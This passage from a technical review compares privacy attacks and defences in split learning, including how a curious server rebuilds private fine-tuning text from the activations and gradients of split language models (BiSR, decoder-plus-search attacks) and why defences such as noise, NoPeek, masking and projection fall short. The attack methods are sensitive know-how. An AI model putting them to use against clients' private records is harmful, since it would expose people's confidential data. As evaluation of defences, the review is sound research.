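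These detectors give the client a reason to quit but leave the server in control, which is consistent with the claim that only a redesigned protocol can take that control away. Against the known attacks, detection is nearly as good as a redesign, since a client that quits after 60 steps has lost very little.

### Training without a returned gradient

One way to redesign the protocol is to hide the activations so that the server cannot train a discriminator on them. *Make Split, not Hijack* (2024) proposes that the client add a random mask to its activations and that several servers process the masked activations using function secret sharing, a cryptographic technique for computing jointly on hidden values.

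A simpler redesign removes the gradient that the client receives from the server. In *Decoupled Split Learning via Auxiliary Loss*, Zihad, Owino and colleagues (2026) attach a small classifier, made of one fully connected layer and a softmax, to the client's last layer. The classifier predicts the label directly from the activations. The client computes a loss from this prediction, updates its own layers straight away and sends the activations to the server, which trains its layers on the real task and sends nothing back. *Lean Clients, Full Accuracy* uses the same principle in SplitFed.

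Zihad and colleagues wanted to reduce communication and memory use. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using ResNet-110, which has 54 blocks, with 12, 17 or 26 of them on the client and one, five or ten clients. Accuracy was on par with ordinary split learning, while communication fell by about half and peak memory use by up to 58%.

This design should prevent hijacking, although that is an inference from how it works. The attack depends on sending the client a false gradient, and here the client accepts no gradient from the server. The server can still train a pilot, an inverse and a discriminator, but it cannot use the discriminator to steer the client's layers. The client therefore needs no detector and faces no false alarms. It can also verify the protection by checking that nothing from the server enters its update.

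The protection depends on the client's layers receiving no gradient from the server. Zihad and colleagues mention a variant in which the client minimises its own loss plus $\lambda$ times the server's, so that the server occasionally sends some information back. They set $\lambda$ to zero to save communication. Any positive $\lambda$ would let the server influence the client's layers again, and the server could make up for a small $\lambda$ by scaling up its gradient, just as it overcame the distance-correlation term.

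In SplitFed, clients also load new weights from the aggregation server every round, so a malicious aggregation server could replace their layers with ones that are easy to invert, without sending any gradient.

The activations leak as before, and in this design the client also sends the labels. FORA uses activations and auxiliary images, so removing the returned gradient should not hinder it. SDAR also needs the server's own layers, which the server still has and trains on the client's activations. Layers trained on a local loss might be somewhat easier or harder to invert than ordinary ones, but the savings in communication are not evidence either way.

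### Passive attacks are harder to catch

Xu and colleagues compared FORA with feature-space hijacking. Without any defence, the two attacks rebuilt images about equally well. Hijacking captured fine detail better but shifted the colours in some images. When the client ran Gradients Scrutinizer, the defence easily detected the hijacking, and the reconstruction failed. FORA returns the correct gradient at every step, so checking gradients cannot detect it.

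The review *Oops!... They Stole it Again* describes the same trade-off in general terms, in which active attacks give the attacker more control but passive ones are harder to detect. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, or a company that would be seriously harmed if caught, has good reason to choose the passive attack. But a malicious server still gains a lot from hijacking when clients do not check their gradients at all, or when their cut is deep enough to defeat passive attacks.

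For clients that check for false gradients, passive reconstruction is now the main practical threat, and recent work on defences concentrates on it. *LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026) assumes an honest-but-curious server and describes reconstruction by the server as "a critical risk", naming SDAR as an example.

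## Split training of language models: why text leaks more easily

Passive reconstruction works better on text than on images. People usually split a language model to fine-tune it, which means taking a model that someone else has already trained on public text and training it a little further on private documents. A hospital might fine-tune a model on patient notes, and split it because it is too large for the hospital's computers or because its owner won't share all the weights.

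### Choosing from a fixed list

A language model divides text into tokens and looks up a vector for each one, called an embedding, in a table. GPT-2, an older and fairly small model that researchers still use, has about 50,000 tokens in its table and 768 numbers in each embedding. Its layers also output 768 numbers per token, so a client that splits GPT-2 sends the server 768 numbers for every token.

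Identifying one token out of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, while an activation of 768 numbers at 32-bit precision takes up 24,576 bits, far more than it needs to identify its token. An attacker can also correct small errors in reconstructed text by replacing a slightly wrong embedding with the nearest one in the embedding table, which can recover the exact token, whereas small errors in every pixel of a reconstructed image leave it blurred.

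The attacker can also check its guesses. In GPT-2 and most other models that generate text, the activation at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. A server with a copy of the client's layers can try candidates for the first token, keep the one whose activation matches, and move on to the next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, recovering a 32-token passage takes at most 32 × 50,000 = 1.6 million attempts, although there are about $10^{150}$ possible passages.

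### The labels are the text

Fine-tuning trains the model to predict each next token, so the labels are the input shifted by one position. In the note "The patient denies chest pain", the label for "The" is "patient" and the label for "patient" is "denies". If the client sends its labels to the main server, as in basic SplitFed, the server can read the whole note except its first token without an attack. In image classification, a label such as "cat" reveals much less about the input.

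A U-shaped split keeps the labels on the client, but the gradients still depend on them. Let $h_t$ be the vector that enters the model's output layer at position $t$. That layer holds one vector $e_v$ for each token $v$, scores the token by $e_v \cdot h_t$, and turns the scores into probabilities $p_v$. Applying the chain rule to the softmax gradient $p - y$ gives

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_t} = e_{\text{next}} - \sum_v p_v\, e_v.$$

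The negated gradient is the true next token's vector minus the average of all tokens' vectors, weighted by the probability the model gave each token. Tokens that the model gave a low probability show up most strongly in the gradient, and in private documents these are often names and unusual details.

If the client's tail has several layers, they distort the gradient on its way back, but the server can still find the labels by gradient matching with the tail's public weights. Miao, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Mirage* that this is easier than gradient matching in federated learning, because the server already has the activations that entered the tail and only has to find the labels, and because batching doesn't blend the records together. The server also knows how long each text is, because its layers need a mask that distinguishes real tokens from padding.

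### A server that already has the client's layers

An attacker has to build a substitute for the client's layers when the target is an image network, but can usually download one when the target is a fine-tuned language model. The company running the server may also have supplied the language model's client layers itself.

This only helps if the client's weights stay close to the public ones. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024) call this the "not-too-far" property in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, and tested it on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. They used LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Before the attack, the client trained its layers on computer code for up to 24,000 steps to move them away from the public version.

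The attack did not get weaker as the size of the added matrices grew from 19.6 to 32.9. It scored 93.2 before the matrices were trained and 95.1 after 24,000 steps. The score, ROUGE-L, runs from 0 to 100 and is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the original and recovered texts. Using only Llama 2's weights, Chen and colleagues then scored 96.5 against Vicuna, a chat model that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama 2. Their comparison with image models suggests that the property may be specific to language models.

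### BiSR

Chen and colleagues' attack, BiSR (bidirectional semi-white-box reconstruction), exploits all of these weaknesses. The attacker is an honest-but-curious main server in a U-shaped split that has some auxiliary text and the public weights of the client's head and tail.

The server first runs the auxiliary text through the public copy of the head and trains a small decoder network to turn the resulting activations back into tokens. It applies the decoder to the client's activations to get a draft of the private text, then refines the draft in two steps. It treats the draft as a guess at the labels and adjusts it until the gradient those labels would produce resembles the one the client sent. It then converts the result to embeddings, adjusts those until the head's output resembles the client's activations, and replaces each embedding with the nearest token in the table.

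In the main experiments, the client ran the first six and last five of Llama 2's 32 blocks. Chen and colleagues attacked the system every 200 steps during training. The auxiliary text was a set of news articles. The table shows ROUGE-L scores on five collections of private text.

| | News | Code | Maths problems | Everyday reasoning | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder trained without the public weights | 50.0 | 60.3 | 42.3 | 32.6 | 47.2 |
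| Gradient matching alone | 80.2 | 84.9 | 82.4 | 77.1 | 74.4 |
| Decoder trained with the public weights | 95.7 | 65.1 | 85.4 | 82.8 | 95.9 |
| Full BiSR | 99.6 | 92.6 | 96.0 | 95.8 | 98.5 |

The news score is inflated because the auxiliary text was the same collection with names and other sensitive words replaced by similar ones. The code score is a better guide to what a server can do when its auxiliary text differs in kind from the private text. The decoder, trained on news, scored only 65.1 on code, but refinement raised this to 92.6. Full BiSR scored between 92.6 and 99.8 on a larger version of GPT-2, and between 86.5 and 100 on ChatGLM3, a model with 6 billion weights.

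Larger batches weakened the refinement steps, which have to adjust all the records together, but they didn't affect the decoder.

### What the gradients add

An attacker that can already read most of the text from the activations might gain little from the gradients. In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, Politis and Pappas (2026) measured this gain on GPT-2, which has twelve layers and 124 million weights. They split the model after the third or sixth layer and used 32-token passages from Wikipedia. The attacker had 32 public passages, the client fine-tuned on another 128, and the attacker tried to reconstruct a further 256. The researchers trained ten models separately and ran the attack twice on each.

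The attacker works in four steps:

1. It runs its 32 public passages through its copy of the client's layers and fits a linear map from the activations back to the embeddings.
2. It applies the map to each activation it observed and lists the 32 tokens whose embeddings point most nearly in the same direction as the result.
3. If it also has the gradients, it keeps the best 16 of those tokens and adds 16 whose embeddings best match the negated gradient at the previous position, since that gradient points towards the next token.
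4. It builds the text from left to right. At each position it extends its two best partial texts with every candidate, runs them through its copy of the client's layers, and keeps the two whose activations come closest to the real ones.

This takes about 2,000 attempts per passage. The checking in step 4 greatly improves recovery. In the companion paper, *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) report that a linear decoder without the search recovered 63.25% of the tokens in Wikipedia text at the same cut, while the attack with the search, still without gradients, recovered 94.20%.

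| Cut after | Attacker's copy of the client's layers | Tokens, activations only | Tokens, with gradients | Exact passages, activations only | Exact passages, with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | Public | 97.39% | 98.29% | 43.13% | 55.51% |
| Layer 3 | Fine-tuned | 97.81% | 98.72% | 51.41% | 66.13% |
| Layer 6 | Public | 94.20% | 97.38% | 13.71% | 37.77% |
| Layer 6 | Fine-tuned | 94.81% | 98.27% | 20.23% | 58.55% |

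With the cut after layer six and the public weights, the gradients raised the attacker's token accuracy from 94.20% to 97.38%, correcting about 55% of the errors. The number of passages rebuilt without a mistake nearly tripled, because all 32 tokens must be correct and small gains per token compound. If errors were independent, the lower accuracy would give $0.942^{32}$, or 15%, of passages exactly right and the higher would give 43%, both close to what the attack achieved.

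Counting only exact matches understates how much the reconstructed passages reveal. The attacker got the first token wrong in almost half of its reconstructions, with or without gradients, but about a third of those errors were only a misplaced space before the right word.

When Politis and Pappas gave the attacker the gradient of a different passage, it recovered 93.91% of the tokens, slightly less than with no gradient, so the gain comes from the information in the gradient. Adding random noise to the gradient gave little protection, and the attacker still recovered 96.83% of the tokens when the noise was as large as the gradient itself. Using the gradient without activations, the attacker recovered 50% of the tokens at layer six and 24% at layer three, probably because the gradient has to pass back through more layers to reach the earlier cut.

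They also tested a defence called secret mixup, in which the client sends a blend of 75% of the true activation and 25% of a decoy taken from earlier training data. The attacker still recovered 83 to 91% of the tokens, depending on the attack and the cut, although it never rebuilt more than 1.48% of passages exactly. It recovered 48 to 66% of names in full and 94 to 97% of numbers, which in a medical note would be doses and test results. The defence also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts new text, by 27 to 32%. The attacks were not designed to counter secret mixup, so a better-informed attacker could do at least as well.

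The experiment used a small model and short passages, and it tested the attack on a frozen copy of the model after training. Live training may add randomness that the frozen copy lacks. Recovery also varied with the type of text in the companion paper, where the linear decoder recovered every token of some artificial clinical notes made from templates but only 65% of the tokens in source code.

### Who the observer would be

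The attacker in the GPT-2 study sees the activations and gradients that cross one cut, but not the labels. In a real deployment, this attacker could be someone tapping the connection or an employee of the server company who can see only the messages. Encrypting the connection stops the eavesdropper but not the employee.

In a basic split, the main server can already read the text from the labels. In a U-shaped split, it has everything the observer has, plus the gradient at the second cut, which is closer to the labels. The study therefore probably understates what this server could recover from the same text.

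The rows for the public weights describe a main server working alone, but a colluding client or aggregation server could give it the fine-tuned weights. The figures without gradients also apply after training, because a client using a split model still sends activations for every prompt.

### The case that text is safe

In *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?*, Yao and Li reached the opposite conclusion, that an honest-but-curious server usually cannot rebuild the text. Their server had the public weights and the activations, and the client ran only the first transformer layer. They adapted UnSplit, which searches for the client's input and weights at the same time, to start from the public weights and look for embeddings instead of pixels.

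In the first training step, the attack recovered 82.57% of the tokens from GPT-2 and between 12% and 44% from five larger models. In the second step, it recovered 0.415% from GPT-2 and no more than 3% from any of the larger models. Yao and Li concluded that the danger is largely confined to the first step, and that clients can avoid it by using public text then.

| | Yao and Li | Chen and colleagues | Politis and Pappas |
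|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Six, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 | Llama 2, ChatGLM3, a larger GPT-2 | GPT-2 |
| First layers on the client | 1 in the main tests | 6 | 3 or 6 |
| Training | Whole model or LoRA, attacked during training | LoRA, attacked during training | Whole model, attacked after training |
| What the attacker had | Public weights, activations | Public weights, activations, gradients, auxiliary text | Public weights, activations, with or without gradients, 32 public passages |
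| Method | Search for input and weights together | Learned decoder, then refinement | Linear decoder, then left-to-right search |
| Recovery once training had begun | Under 12% of tokens on Wikipedia text | ROUGE-L of 87 to 100 | 94 to 98% of tokens |

The split point cannot explain the disagreement, because Yao and Li's client kept the fewest layers and so should have leaked the most. The model and training method don't explain it either, since both teams attacked Llama 2 fine-tuned with LoRA. Yao and Li recovered about 7% of the tokens, while Chen and colleagues scored at least 92.6.

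The studies differ in their attacks. Yao and Li ruled out learned decoders, reasoning that a server with no knowledge of the private data could not train one on similar text. Chen and colleagues tested how similar the text has to be by training the decoder on one collection and attacking another. Without refinement, the scores ranged from 39 to 97, so training on a different kind of text makes the decoder worse but seldom useless. Politis and Pappas needed only 32 passages, although these came from the same source as the private ones.

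Yao and Li's learning rate also suggests that the activations still carried the text and the search was failing to find it. When they trained the whole model, the rate was 0.000005, and their optimiser changes each weight by at most about that much in its first step. Weights in GPT-2 are typically thousands of times larger, so the client's layers were almost the same in the second step as in the first, and their activations revealed almost the same information.

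As with UnSplit on images, the search can find a wrong input whose activations match. It also solves for the whole text at once, which means nearly 800,000 unknown numbers at the usual length of 1,024 tokens.

Their follow-up tests fit this explanation. When they switched off dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, recovery in the second step rose above 80% on GPT-2. Recovery was also above 80% when they shortened the inputs to 128 tokens, but fell below 1% at 256. Yao and Li take these results as evidence that dropout and long inputs protect text, which is true against this attack. Longer inputs don't make recovery much harder for a decoder, which reads each activation separately, or for the left-to-right search, which settles one position at a time. In another set of tests in *LLM-Attack Suite*, a linear decoder recovered between 77% and 90% of the tokens, though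 those tests only included passages of up to 128 tokens, well short of 1,024.

Yao and Li also credit layer normalisation, which they say keeps averages of the training data that the server lacks. But standard layer normalisation computes its averages from the vector it is processing, so a server with the same weights gets the same result.

One proposed remedy is to use public text for the first training step. Chen and colleagues tried a much stronger version of this when they tested the not-too-far property, training on other text for up to 24,000 steps, and it didn't weaken the BiSR attack.

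### Why noise is a poor fix

The obvious response is to add noise to the activations. With images there is some hope of hiding the private details and keeping the useful ones. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, argue that this separation breaks down for language models:

1. The server can run its output through its own copy of the client's tail and get a prediction of every next token.
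2. The next tokens are the client's labels, and the labels are the text.
3. Fine-tuning exists to make those same predictions accurate.

In this account, the attacker's decoder is the model that the client is training, so noise strong enough to ruin the decoder also ruins the training. The paper's defence, PrivPair, tries to avoid this problem by having the client disguise its activations in a way that only the client can undo.

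The argument is weaker than it looks, because predicting a token is different from recovering it. The activation at one position contains nothing about the next token beyond what the text so far implies, so this decoder is right only as often as the model is, and it cannot produce a name that the text doesn't make predictable. The attacks that recover names decode each token from its own activation. Noise could in principle obscure a name and still leave enough information for most predictions. But a language model must also predict the second mention of the name, which requires information about the first.

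The measurements still support the practical conclusion. In a second GPT-2 experiment, Politis and Pappas let the server train only a few consecutive layers, and rounded the messages to 8 bits, or to 4 bits with noise added to the gradients. The table compares the damage to the model with how much more text a linear decoder recovered than always guessing the most common token would.

| Protection | First layer the server trained (counting from 0) | Extra loss on new text (nats) | Tokens recovered beyond guessing (percentage points) |
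|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit rounding | 0 or 1 | 0.13–0.53 | 91–92 |
| 8-bit rounding | 2 | 1.08–1.37 | 69 |
| 8-bit rounding | 3 | 3.98–4.24 | 2 |
| 4-bit rounding and noise | 0 to 3 | 4.14–5.14 | 0 or less |

An extra loss of 4 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 1/55 of the probability it otherwise would. In every setting that stopped the decoder, the model was close to useless.

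Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off on Llama 2. Increasing the noise on the activations ruined the model, raising its perplexity from 32 to 269. Yet the score of the BiSR attack that refines its draft using the gradients fell only from 76 to 56, partly because noise on the activations does not hide the gradient that the client sends at the other cut.

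## Defences that change what the client sends

The main server can train its layers only if the activations carry information about the records, and an attacker can use the same information to rebuild the records. Client-side defences add noise to the activations, discard part of them or disguise them, to try to keep what training needs while revealing less of the rest.

For a classifier this looks possible in principle, because naming one of ten classes takes about 3.3 bits and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Cihangiroglu and colleagues express the difference with mutual information, $I$, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For a record $x$ with label $y$ and activations $A$,

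$$I(x; A) = I(y; A) + I(x; A \mid y).$$

Training needs the first term on the right, which measures what the activations reveal about the label. The second term measures what they reveal about the record beyond its label, and an ideal defence would remove it. But client layers that kept only the information about the label would be a complete classifier, and the client would not need a server. A client that runs only a few early layers has not separated the information useful for predicting the label from the rest, so it has to send a good deal of both. A defence can remove even less from a language model's activations, because the labels are the text itself.

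### Guarantees and test results

A formal guarantee is a theorem that limits what any attacker can learn, even with a method not yet invented, as long as the client runs the defence exactly as the theorem assumes. Measured resistance shows only that particular attacks did badly against a defence with the settings tested. Most recent defences for split training offer measured resistance, while formal guarantees come mainly from differential privacy.

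A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $x$ and $y$ that differ in one record and any set $R$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(y) \in R] + \delta.$$

Differential privacy requires the output to be nearly as likely without a person's record as with it. Epsilon sets how close the two probabilities must be, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's record is in the data. If $\delta$ is zero, seeing the output can raise that estimate to at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, which is 52% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 62% for 0.5, 73% for 1 and 99% for 5. The guarantee is therefore strong when epsilon is well below 1 and weak when it is 5.

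To satisfy differential privacy, the client limits how much one record can change the output and adds random noise in proportion to that limit. An average over thousands of records needs little noise because each record contributes little to it. An activation, however, comes from a single record, so the noise has to hide everything that distinguishes that record from any other.

Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Client-Cooperative Split Learning*, apply the definition directly to activations. The client scales each activation down so that the absolute values of its numbers add up to at most $S$. Replacing the record can then change those numbers by at most $2S$ in total, so the client adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $2S/\varepsilon$ to each number. If the activation has 4,096 numbers and $\varepsilon$ is 1, the absolute values of the noise add up to about $8{,}192\,S$,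 while those of the activation add up to at most $S$.

### SplitFed's two noise points

Thapa and colleagues add noise in two places because each server receives something different. The first protects the weights that a client sends to the aggregation server. After receiving the cut-layer gradient, the client computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each record, shortens any that are longer than a bound $C'$, and adds Gaussian noise:

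$$\bar{g}_i = \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C')}, \qquad \tilde{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(\bar{g}_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C'^2 I)\big).$$

The client updates its layers with $\tilde{g}$ and sends the resulting weights as usual. For a single step, a noise scale of $\sigma = \sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\varepsilon$ is enough for $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, $\sigma$ is about 9.7, but the experiment used 1.3. Thapa and colleagues track the privacy loss with the moments accountant, which permits a smaller $\sigma$ when each step uses a small random sample of the records. Whether a whole run achieves $\varepsilon = 0.5$ therefore depends on the batch size and the number of steps.

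Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that this noise does not stop the activations from leaking to the main server, although it affects them somewhat after the first round. The client computes its activations from the original record, and the noise changes only the weights it uses.

Their second measure is a noise layer inside the client's part of the network, which borrows from PixelDP, a technique for making image classifiers robust to small malicious changes in the input. The noise layer comes after an early layer of the network and adds Laplace noise to that layer's output:

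$$A^P = A + \mathrm{Lap}\left(\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon'}\right), \qquad \Delta = \max_{x \ne x'} \frac{\lVert A(x) - A(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}.$$

The client's remaining layers receive only the noisy values, and no later computation on them can weaken the guarantee. But $\Delta$ is the ratio of the change in the output to the change in the input, so $\varepsilon'$ applies to pairs of images that are a distance of 1 apart. For images at distance $D$, the bound loosens to $e^{D\varepsilon'}$. Two different handwritten digits are typically about 10 apart when pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an $\varepsilon'$ of 0.5 bounds the ratio between their output probabilities only at $e^5$, or about 148. The definition is better suited to PixelDP's original purpose, defending against an attacker who makes small changes, than to hiding which digit a client holds. Thapa and colleagues leave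 the detailed analysis and mathematical guarantees for this layer to future work.

They tested both measures together in version 1 of SplitFed, using AlexNet on MNIST with five clients and 50 rounds of five local passes each. They fixed $\varepsilon$ at 0.5 for the client's weights and varied $\varepsilon'$.

| $\varepsilon'$ for the noise layer | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | No noise layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
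| Test accuracy | 40% | 64% | 73% | 77% | 78% |

Without either kind of noise, the same network reached 96.9% in the main comparison, which ran for 200 rounds of one local pass. Most of the gap between 96.9% and 78% probably comes from the noise on the gradients, though the two runs also differed in length. Even though MNIST is an easy task, the model misclassifies most digits at the only setting in the table with a strong privacy guarantee.

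Thapa and colleagues did not attack the noisy system, but others have. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a gradient-matching attack that also uses the activations, run on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100. The attack completely rebuilt images from plain SplitFed. Wang, Wu and colleagues then set $\varepsilon$ to 5 for the weights and lowered $\varepsilon'$ from 5 to 0.1. High values of $\varepsilon'$ gave limited protection. Only 0.1 stopped the attack, and accuracy then fell from 51.4% to 38.9%.

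### How the guarantee weakens over repeated rounds

Each release of noisy data uses up some of the privacy budget. Under the simplest composition rule, a client that runs $b$ steps, each $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private, can guarantee only $(b\varepsilon, b\delta)$-privacy overall. The moments accountant gives a better bound, in which epsilon grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so running a hundred times as many steps raises epsilon about tenfold.

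SplitFed clients send activations for every record on every pass, with fresh noise each time. In the MNIST experiment, each record went through the noise layer 250 times. At $\varepsilon' = 0.5$ per pass, adding these up gives a total of 125, which is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. The client's weights change slowly late in training, so a server that stores everything it receives has many noisy versions of nearly the same activations. Averaging 250 independent copies would shrink the noise about sixteenfold.

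In the CIFAR-100 test, a client took part in about 100 of the 1,000 rounds, with five local passes each. Under the simple rule of adding up the $\varepsilon'$ of every pass, 0.1 per pass comes to 50, so the noise that stopped the attack gave almost no privacy guarantee for the whole run. The only evidence that it protected anything is that this one attack failed.

Deng and colleagues avoid the build-up by adding noise only once. Their client runs its records through a pretrained encoder, adds the noise, stores the results and sends the same noisy activations in every round, so repeated use reveals nothing new. However, the client's layers can never be trained, because any change to them would require new activations and new noise. Fixed layers suit their setting, in which several other clients share the server's work and the data owner drops out after the upload. The method would remove the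 federated half of SplitFed, which exists to train the clients' layers.

Deng and colleagues report that their defence did not reduce accuracy, while the similarity of reconstructed images to the originals fell from 0.50 to 0.03. With as much noise as their method requires, a model can stay accurate only if the activations are small or epsilon is large. If epsilon is large, the attack result is better evidence of protection than the theorem.

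### Penalising resemblance

A client can also train its layers to produce activations that resemble the records less. NoPeek does this by adding a penalty, $\lambda \cdot \mathrm{dCor}(X, f_C(X))$, to the loss for the task. This is the distance-correlation term that a hijacking server can outweigh with its own loss. To compute it on a batch, the client measures the distance between every pair of records, and between every pair of activations. It centres both tables of distances by subtracting the row and column averages and adding back the overall average, which gives $a_{jk}$ and $b_{jk}$. Then

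$$\mathrm{dCor}^2 = \frac{\sum_{j,k} a_{jk} b_{jk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{j,k} a_{jk}^2 \, \sum_{j,k} b_{jk}^2}}.$$

The value is high when records that are far apart have activations that are far apart. A low value shows that the activations do not preserve the distances between records in the batch, but it sets no limit on how much any single activation reveals.

Jin and colleagues tested NoPeek as a baseline for their own defence on four language models of 3 to 14 billion weights, computing the distance correlation on the input embeddings. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Banking77, a set of customer requests in 77 categories. The model classified 70.9% of them correctly without a defence and none correctly with NoPeek. BiSR, the attack that decodes activations and refines the result with gradients, still recovered the requests with a ROUGE-1 score of 0.97. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in individual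 words between the recovered and original text, from 0 to 1. On the largest model, Ministral 14B, accuracy fell only from 76.9% to 72.7%, and BiSR scored 0.89 instead of 1.00.

Jin and colleagues describe tuning the strength of each baseline, which helps address the concern that researchers have an incentive to make competing methods look weak. The penalty also suits text poorly, because an attacker identifies each token from its own activation without needing the distances between passages.

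### Random masks and group averages

Wang and colleagues use randomness in the client's layers instead of added noise. They freeze the weights $w$ at random initial values or pretrained ones and train a probability $\theta$ for each weight, so the network learns which of its fixed weights to use. For every batch, the client draws a mask $M$ of zeros and ones from these probabilities and computes its activations with $w \odot M$, which keeps only the weights where the mask is one. At the end of a round, the client draws a new mask and sends it for averaging, which takes one bit per weight.

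The server has the frozen weights and the probabilities, but cannot tell which mask produced a given set of activations. Wang and colleagues use pictures to show that the gradient-matching attack that defeated plain SplitFed failed to rebuild recognisable images. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 51.0%, compared with 51.4% without the defence. On FEMNIST, which has handwriting from different people, the method reached 81.9% against 78.5% for SplitFed, because each client also keeps some of its masks private. When every client shared all its masks, accuracy on FEMNIST was only 68.4%.

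Their theory supports the defence less than it appears to. One theorem puts a lower bound on the error of a server that guesses the mask. The bound for each wrong guess $\hat{M}$ is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of $w \odot (\hat{M} - M)$, where $M$ is the true mask. If a wrong guess matches the true mask across any whole row, that row of the matrix is all zeros, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero and the guess adds nothing to the bound. Such guesses become more common as training pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1.

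A second theorem concerns differential privacy, and it still requires Laplace noise on the activations. Masking then improves $\varepsilon$ to

$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{amp}} = \ln\big((1 - c^d)\,e^{\varepsilon} + c^d\big),$$

where $d$ is the number of masked weights and $c$, which is below 0.5, is the smallest probability allowed. With 1,000 weights, $c^d$ is less than $10^{-300}$, so the improvement is far too small to matter.

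The remaining evidence for the defence is its resistance to one attack, gradient matching. A server could mount a stronger attack by drawing its own masks from the known probabilities, running auxiliary images through the masked layers and training a decoder that works for any mask. Wang and colleagues also let a single server train the later layers and average the masks, arguing that the masks protect the data, but this gives up the separation between the two servers.

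In *Guarding the Middle*, Zaland, Mistry and Bhuyan (2026) use a U-shaped split with ten clients. Each client adds Gaussian noise to its images before running its first layers. To hide each client in a group, the activations of at least three clients are averaged before they reach the training server. Every client in the group gets back the same output and computes the loss against its own labels.

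The attacker is a training server that knows the architecture of the client's first layers and trains an inversion network on similar images. The table shows the SSIM of its reconstructions for ResNet-18.

| | No defence | Noise only | Averaging only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.922 | 0.752 | 0.547 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.846 | 0.758 | 0.852 | 0.572 |

Zaland and colleagues report that the final model's accuracy stayed within 2 to 2.5% of the undefended one. Their other results are weaker evidence for the defence. On a small convolutional network and on ResNet-50, the attack scored below 0.14 without any defence, so there was little to protect against. On the two greyscale datasets with ResNet-18, the reconstructions had a lower mean squared error with the defence on, so by this measure they were closer to the originals. Moving the cut one block deeper reduced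 the SSIM on CIFAR-10 from 0.547 to 0.035, a bigger change than the defence made.

They describe the noise, which has a level of 0.1 per pixel, as differential privacy but report no epsilon. Even if pixel values run only from 0 to 1, two CIFAR-10 images can be $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ apart, hundreds of times the noise level, so noise this small gives no useful privacy guarantee for a whole image.

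The averaging also shifts trust to the parameter server, which computes it. This server averages the clients' first and last layers too, so it holds each client's activations together with the weights that produced them. Zaland and colleagues treat only the training server as curious. If two clients in a group of three give their activations to the training server, the server can multiply the average by three, subtract those activations and obtain the third client's exactly.

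### Sending fewer numbers

Cihangiroglu and colleagues have the client discard most of each activation. In LightSplit, their method for U-shaped splits, the server draws a random matrix $R$ before training, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns of length 1 at right angles to one another, and sends it to every client. The client turns an activation $z$ of $d$ numbers into

$$\tilde{z} = R^{\top} z,$$

which has only $k$ numbers. In the main tests $d$ is 4,096 and $k$ is 512, 256 or 128. The server computes $R\tilde{z}$ to get back to the original size, or trains a small network to do so, and runs its layers on the result. Nothing the server does can restore the part of $z$ that the projection removed. The method also cuts traffic. Training on CIFAR-10 with five clients needed 152.6 gigabytes of activations and gradients without it, and 4.8 gigabytes with $k = 128$.

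The model can still learn because a random projection roughly preserves the distances between points, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Two pictures of cats stay close together and a picture of a truck stays far away. NoPeek tries to scramble these same distances, so the projection also preserves some of what an attacker wants. Cihangiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that the lemma gives no privacy guarantee by itself. They also cite earlier work showing that an attacker with a generative model of the data can recover a signal from far fewer measurements than the signal has values.

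To remove more of the detail, they add a penalty that pulls activations of the same class together:

$$L_{\mathrm{WCC}} = \sum_{c} \frac{1}{|S_c|} \sum_{i \in S_c} \lVert \tilde{z}_i - \mu_c \rVert^2.$$

Here $S_c$ is the set of records in the batch with label $c$, and $\mu_c$ is the average of their projected activations. The client computes this itself, so the labels stay private. At full strength, all records in a class would produce the same activation, and the server could learn only what an average member of the class looks like. Cihangiroglu and colleagues treat this as the most protection their method can give. It protects little if each class is one person, because the class average then shows that person's face.

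LightSplit was tested against the SDAR, FORA and UnSplit attacks, with the attacker given the matrix $R$. The table shows SDAR's results on CIFAR-10 with $k = 512$. LPIPS measures the distance between two images using features from a neural network, and higher values mean the images are less alike.

| | SSIM | Mean squared error | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.832 | 0.0076 | 0.290 |
| Projection only | 0.524 | 0.0163 | 0.468 |
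| Projection and weak penalty (0.01) | 0.374 | 0.0263 | 0.497 |
| Projection and strong penalty (0.1) | 0.527 | 0.0191 | 0.533 |

The reconstructions are clearly worse, but the activations still reveal a good deal. Even the highest error is less than half the error of about 0.06 that a blank image of average colour would give. The strong penalty did better than the weak one on one measure and worse on the other two.

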